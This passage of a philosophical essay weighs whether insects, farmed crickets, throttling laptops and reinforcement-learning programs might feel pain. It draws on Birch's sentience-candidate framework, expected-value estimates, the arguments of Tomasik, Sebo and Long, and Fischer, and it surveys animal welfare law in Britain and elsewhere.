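| Feeling in all life | Yes | No | Rejects the third premise, and makes the fly's escape from heat unnecessary as evidence |

Someone who rejects the third premise can consistently attribute pain to the fly and deny it to the laptop, but rejecting the premise isn't evidence that the fly is in pain. Two of the positions imply that the fly probably has some experience. However, integrated information theory doesn't settle whether any of that experience is painful, and the view that all living things feel implies that bacteria feel too.

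An overheating laptop is also a poor case for choosing between these positions, because its throttling isn't pain under any of them. They differ much more on a computer that simulates a fly's brain neuron by neuron. If the fly feels the heat and the simulation is detailed enough to share its organisation, Chalmers's principle implies that the computer feels it too. Integrated information theory implies that the computer feels almost nothing, and Seth would doubt that it feels anything, even if the simulation reproduced the fly's behaviour exactly.

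## What a small chance of pain justifies

Farmers kill insects and programmers write software before anyone has settled which of these positions is right. How much care they should take therefore depends on the chance that the insects or software feel pain. One approach is to ask whether the evidence makes sentience a serious possibility and, if so, which precautions would be reasonable. Another is to estimate the probability of pain and multiply it by the amount of pain at stake.

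### Sentience candidates

Without using numbers, Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. A system that falls short is an "investigation priority" if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity already affects it in ways that would matter if it were one.

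Being unable to rule out sentience is not enough, because current theories are too immature to rule it out in anything. But sentience doesn't have to be likely, and Birch sets no minimum probability. On one scale used in the British government, a "realistic possibility" starts at 40 per cent, which he thinks is too demanding. He accepts that deciding what it would be irresponsible to ignore is partly a value judgement, so two panels could read the same studies and disagree.

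Birch classes all adult insects as sentience candidates. He thinks the evidence is already sufficient for bees and fruit flies. He extends the status to other adult insects because they all have a central complex, and because he had already accepted all fish on the similar ground that they share midbrain structures. He calls this a delicate judgement and says that other experts might reasonably treat most insects as investigation priorities instead. He puts larvae, whose central complex is not fully developed, in that category. The distinction matters for farming because many insect farms kill black soldier flies and mealworms as larvae.

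As of December 2023, Birch thought that no language model was a sentience candidate, mainly because nobody had a solid test for sentience in them. He does not assess cooling routines, but an overheating laptop fails both of his conditions. Throttling is hardly evidence of feeling, and nobody could design a precaution for it, because even if the laptop feels something when it throttles, nobody knows whether the throttling is the pain or the relief from it. For a cricket, the precaution is clearer, since a quicker death would spare it some pain if it feels heat.

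Birch would, however, class a neuron-by-neuron simulation of an insect's brain as a candidate if it behaved as the insect does.

### Proportionate precautions

Being a sentience candidate starts a discussion about which precautions are proportionate, but it doesn't give an animal rights. Birch wants a panel of about 150 ordinary citizens to lead that discussion, with experts supplying the facts. The panel would apply four tests to each proposal, such as a requirement that cricket farms stop killing with steam and use a faster method.

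- **Permissibility in principle.** The measure must not violate basic rights or shared moral values. A rule about slaughter does neither.
- **Adequacy.** It must reduce the risk of suffering to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible option would.
- **Reasonable necessity.** It must not cost more than adequacy requires. Closing every cricket farm might fail here if a faster method is adequate.
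- **Consistency.** It must fit the way society handles similar risks, such as the slaughter of crabs or chickens, unless there is a good reason for the difference.

Birch doubts that such a panel would ban driving or pesticides, although both kill huge numbers of insects. He proposes licensing companies that farm candidates or investigation priorities not yet covered by welfare rules. To get a licence, a company would have to follow a code of practice, and pay independent experts to write one if none existed. Farmed larvae, as investigation priorities, would therefore get some protection while their status remained unclear.

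People can use this procedure to reach a decision without agreeing on how likely insect pain is. But they may also decide to do nothing, and Birch says he would accept that as public policy.

### Multiplying the chance by the numbers

Expected-value reasoning multiplies the probability of an outcome by its size. Suppose that killing a cricket with heat takes one minute. If *p* is the chance that crickets feel pain, *w* is how bad that minute is compared with a minute of similar pain in a human, and *n* is the number killed each year, then

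expected pain per year = *p* × *w* × *n*

in minutes of human pain. The headline of the Down To Earth article on the cricket-grooming experiment gives a figure of 370 billion crickets farmed for food every year. The other values are invented. With *p* at 1 in 10 and *w* at 1 in 100, the result is 370 million minutes, or about 700 years of human pain every year.

For computers, every value has to be invented. Suppose there are two billion of them and each throttles for one minute ten times a day. That makes 7.3 trillion minutes a year. Using the same *w* for both, the totals are:

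| Assumed chance of pain | Crickets | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 370 million minutes | 7.3 billion minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7 million minutes | 73 million minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3,700 minutes | 73,000 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3.7 minutes | 73 minutes |

If the crickets and the computers are equally likely to feel pain, the computers matter about twenty times as much. If the chance is 1 in 10 for the crickets and 1 in a million for the computers, the crickets matter about five thousand times as much. If the crickets' chance stays at 1 in 10, the computers matter more once their chance rises above about 1 in 200.

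We can't choose a row for the computers by experiment, because watching a chip throttle doesn't change the probability that it feels pain. Evidence does change the probability for insects, but the size of the change is disputed and depends on how much the eight criteria overlap.

The totals are also averages over two possibilities. If crickets feel pain as assumed, the yearly total is 3.7 billion minutes, and if they don't, it is zero. Birch would let a citizens' panel see calculations like these but would not treat the results as decisive, because people disagree about the probabilities and any weighting of harms against benefits involves value judgements.

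### Tomasik on programs that learn from reward

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, applies this kind of reasoning to reinforcement learners, programs that receive a numerical reward after each action and learn to get more of it. Many of them learn from a reward-prediction error:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the value the program predicted for its previous state, *r* is the reward it received, *V*(*s*′) is the predicted value of its new state, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. Suppose the program predicted 5, received 1 and reached a state worth 3. With *γ* at 0.99, the error is 1 + 2.97 − 5 = −1.03, so the program lowers its estimate of the earlier state. Bursts of dopamine in the mammalian midbrain carry a very similar signal.

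Tomasik argues that sentience comes in degrees and that these programs perform a simple form of an operation closely tied to animals' welfare. He concludes that they have very small but nonzero moral importance. He argues that readers who think a system either feels or doesn't should still give such programs at least a small chance of feeling, so the programs matter slightly in expectation.

Tomasik guesses that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than a program for each learning update, but a computer can run thousands of updates in the time a fly takes for one. The two factors roughly cancel, so the programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. Tomasik says he made up the first factor. If it were a thousand times larger, the programs would matter about a thousandth as much as an insect. He considered insects by far the greater concern, because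 there were about ten billion billion of them and far fewer students of artificial intelligence. Companies now train programs by reinforcement on a much larger scale than a student's laptop could in 2014, so the same method would give a much larger total today.

Calculating the expected value of a program's experience requires guessing whether the experience is good or bad, as well as how likely and how intense it is. Tomasik points out that the first guess is difficult. Suppose a program acts for exactly 100 steps and gets −1 whenever it hits a wall and 0 otherwise. Adding 2 to every reward turns these into 1 and 2. The total rises by 200 whatever the program does, so the best course of action stays the same and the program avoids walls just as before. It would be absurd if this change had turned suffering into pleasure. Tomasik suggests that a state is bad because the system tries to get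 out of it, but he admits that avoiding one thing is often the same as seeking another. His advice to train programs with rewards instead of punishments may therefore achieve nothing, which he partly concedes when he says that the sign of the number may not be enough.

### Swamping by thermostats and subroutines

If learning programs count because they pursue goals, simpler systems may count too. Tomasik extends this reasoning to thermostats, route planners and query optimisers, the parts of databases that choose the fastest way to answer a request. He even mentions proteins, which fold to minimise energy. He says the importance of these systems can be "exceedingly minuscule". But their combined importance could still dominate unless the weight given to each is small enough to offset their number, and he gives no way to work out how small it is.

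It is also unclear how many minds to count. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik considers systems that resemble a global workspace. A stock exchange broadcasts each new price to thousands of trading programs, which record it and adjust what they do. A company passes important news up to its chief executive, who sends decisions back down. Its divisions do the same on a smaller scale, and perhaps so do processes inside each worker's brain. The sceptical character in the dialogue asks how to count minds nested inside one another and how much weight each should get. Tomasik's character mostly leaves this to more intelligent descendants. The same problem applies to a laptop, where the possible mind could be the whole machine, each thermal zone or each running program.

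Multiplying the chance of pain by the amount of pain, with no lower limit on the chance, can let query optimisers outweigh every animal on Earth, depending on a number nobody can estimate. This is a serious objection, because a method with that result gives no practical guidance. We can avoid the result by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, but then we have to specify the threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

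In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people have a duty to give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of consciousness. For the sake of argument, they count 1 in 1,000 as non-negligible. They go through features that consciousness might require, such as a living body or a global workspace, and argue that only unreasonably confident assumptions would put the chance of AI consciousness in 2030 below that level.

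The threshold is easy to reach. If consciousness required five features, and a system had an independent 1 in 4 chance of meeting each requirement, its chance of meeting all five would be 1 in 1,024. Someone who wants a much lower figure has to be more pessimistic about several features or nearly certain about one. A biological naturalist such as Seth could reach a lower figure by being nearly certain that only living things are conscious. The argument is about the AI systems of 2030, and it gives little reason to think that a throttling laptop might be conscious, since the laptop lacks almost everything on the list.

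A threshold of this kind solves the swamping problem only if thermostats fall below it, and that depends on the same unmeasured probability. Tomasik is right that the probability shouldn't be exactly zero, because by Bayes' rule no evidence could then raise it. But a probability above zero can still be extremely small. At one chance in 10³⁰, all the throttling in the example would amount to far less than a billionth of a second of human pain a year. A figure as high as 1 in 1,000 needs support, and in the laptop's case it has none. Birch similarly argues, without using numbers, that speculation belongs in the seminar room until there is evidence for it.

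### Fischer on the benefit of the doubt

The philosopher Bob Fischer argues in Asterisk that the evidence for insects is much better than that. He describes a recent experiment in which a Korean team put the human capsaicin receptor, which flies lack, into fruit flies' nociceptors. Ordinary larvae ignored capsaicin on their skin, but the altered larvae curled and rolled. Altered adults that had gone 18 hours without food sipped liquid containing capsaicin, then ran off and rubbed their mouthparts. When they were offered nothing else, they eventually starved.

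The experiment shows that signals from a fly's nociceptors can outweigh even extreme hunger. It doesn't distinguish pain from nociception, because the receptor was in the nociceptors. Fischer adds that researchers use flies to study human pain, and that it would be strange if a model of pain felt none. But flies could be good models of nociception, and useful for testing drugs that act on it, without feeling anything.

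Fischer argues more broadly that insect sentience remains a serious possibility whichever way one approaches the question. Some theories of consciousness imply it and others don't. The rule that similar effects probably have similar causes supports it, and so do the kinds of learning that seem to need awareness in humans. Fischer concludes that we should give insects the benefit of the doubt because we don't know enough to refuse it. Birch rejects that reason alone as too low a standard, and Fischer concedes that the rule about similar causes might also support consciousness in plants and language models. Positive evidence from experiments makes his case for insects stronger.

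Fischer also warns against rejecting a conclusion because it would be inconvenient. He has caught himself reasoning that insects don't matter, that they would matter if they were sentient, and that they therefore can't be sentient. He suspects that if ants were as large and rare as rhinos, he would find it very hard to deny that they feel. He would still control mosquitoes to save children from disease, use flies in research and spray crops. He wants insects to get some consideration without dominating moral decisions, but simply multiplying the chance that they are sentient by their numbers doesn't set that limit.

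### Whether machines take attention from animals

Birch worries that language models will attract sympathy because they imitate people so well, and that campaigns on their behalf could draw attention and money away from animals that probably do feel. Tomasik says that people care about robots with faces but would be unlikely to donate to help an algorithm running unseen in a data centre. Both think that sympathy depends on appearances. This puts insects at a disadvantage, because they have neither a human voice nor an expressive face.

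Neither writer offers evidence that concern for machines reduces concern for animals. Concern for machines might instead make people more willing to take unfamiliar minds seriously. The worry is still a reason to spend money first on precautions with a clear purpose, which at present favours research into how farms kill insects over anything done for laptops.

### What the law covers

Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires policymakers to have due regard to the welfare of sentient animals, but it doesn't ban any particular way of treating them. It covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. The government added the last two groups after the 2021 review by Birch, Burn and their colleagues. The Act doesn't cover insects, although ministers can add other invertebrates by regulation.

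A separate set of English rules from 2015 forbids causing avoidable pain when killing an animal, and Birch notes that the relevant part explicitly includes invertebrates. He thinks the rules arguably make it illegal to boil a crab alive, but are too ambiguous for a prosecution to be likely. He does not claim that they protect farmed insects.

Switzerland and New Zealand prohibit boiling live decapods without stunning them first. Norway's Animal Welfare Act is unusual in naming an insect, the honey bee. The European Union has approved new insect foods for people since 2021. Sebo and Jason Schukraft, whom Birch quotes, expected insect farming to grow fiftyfold within a decade. Birch found that farms were boiling, freezing, steaming, crushing and shredding insects without any standard code of practice. He thinks shredding may be the best of these methods for now because it destroys the brain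 quickly.
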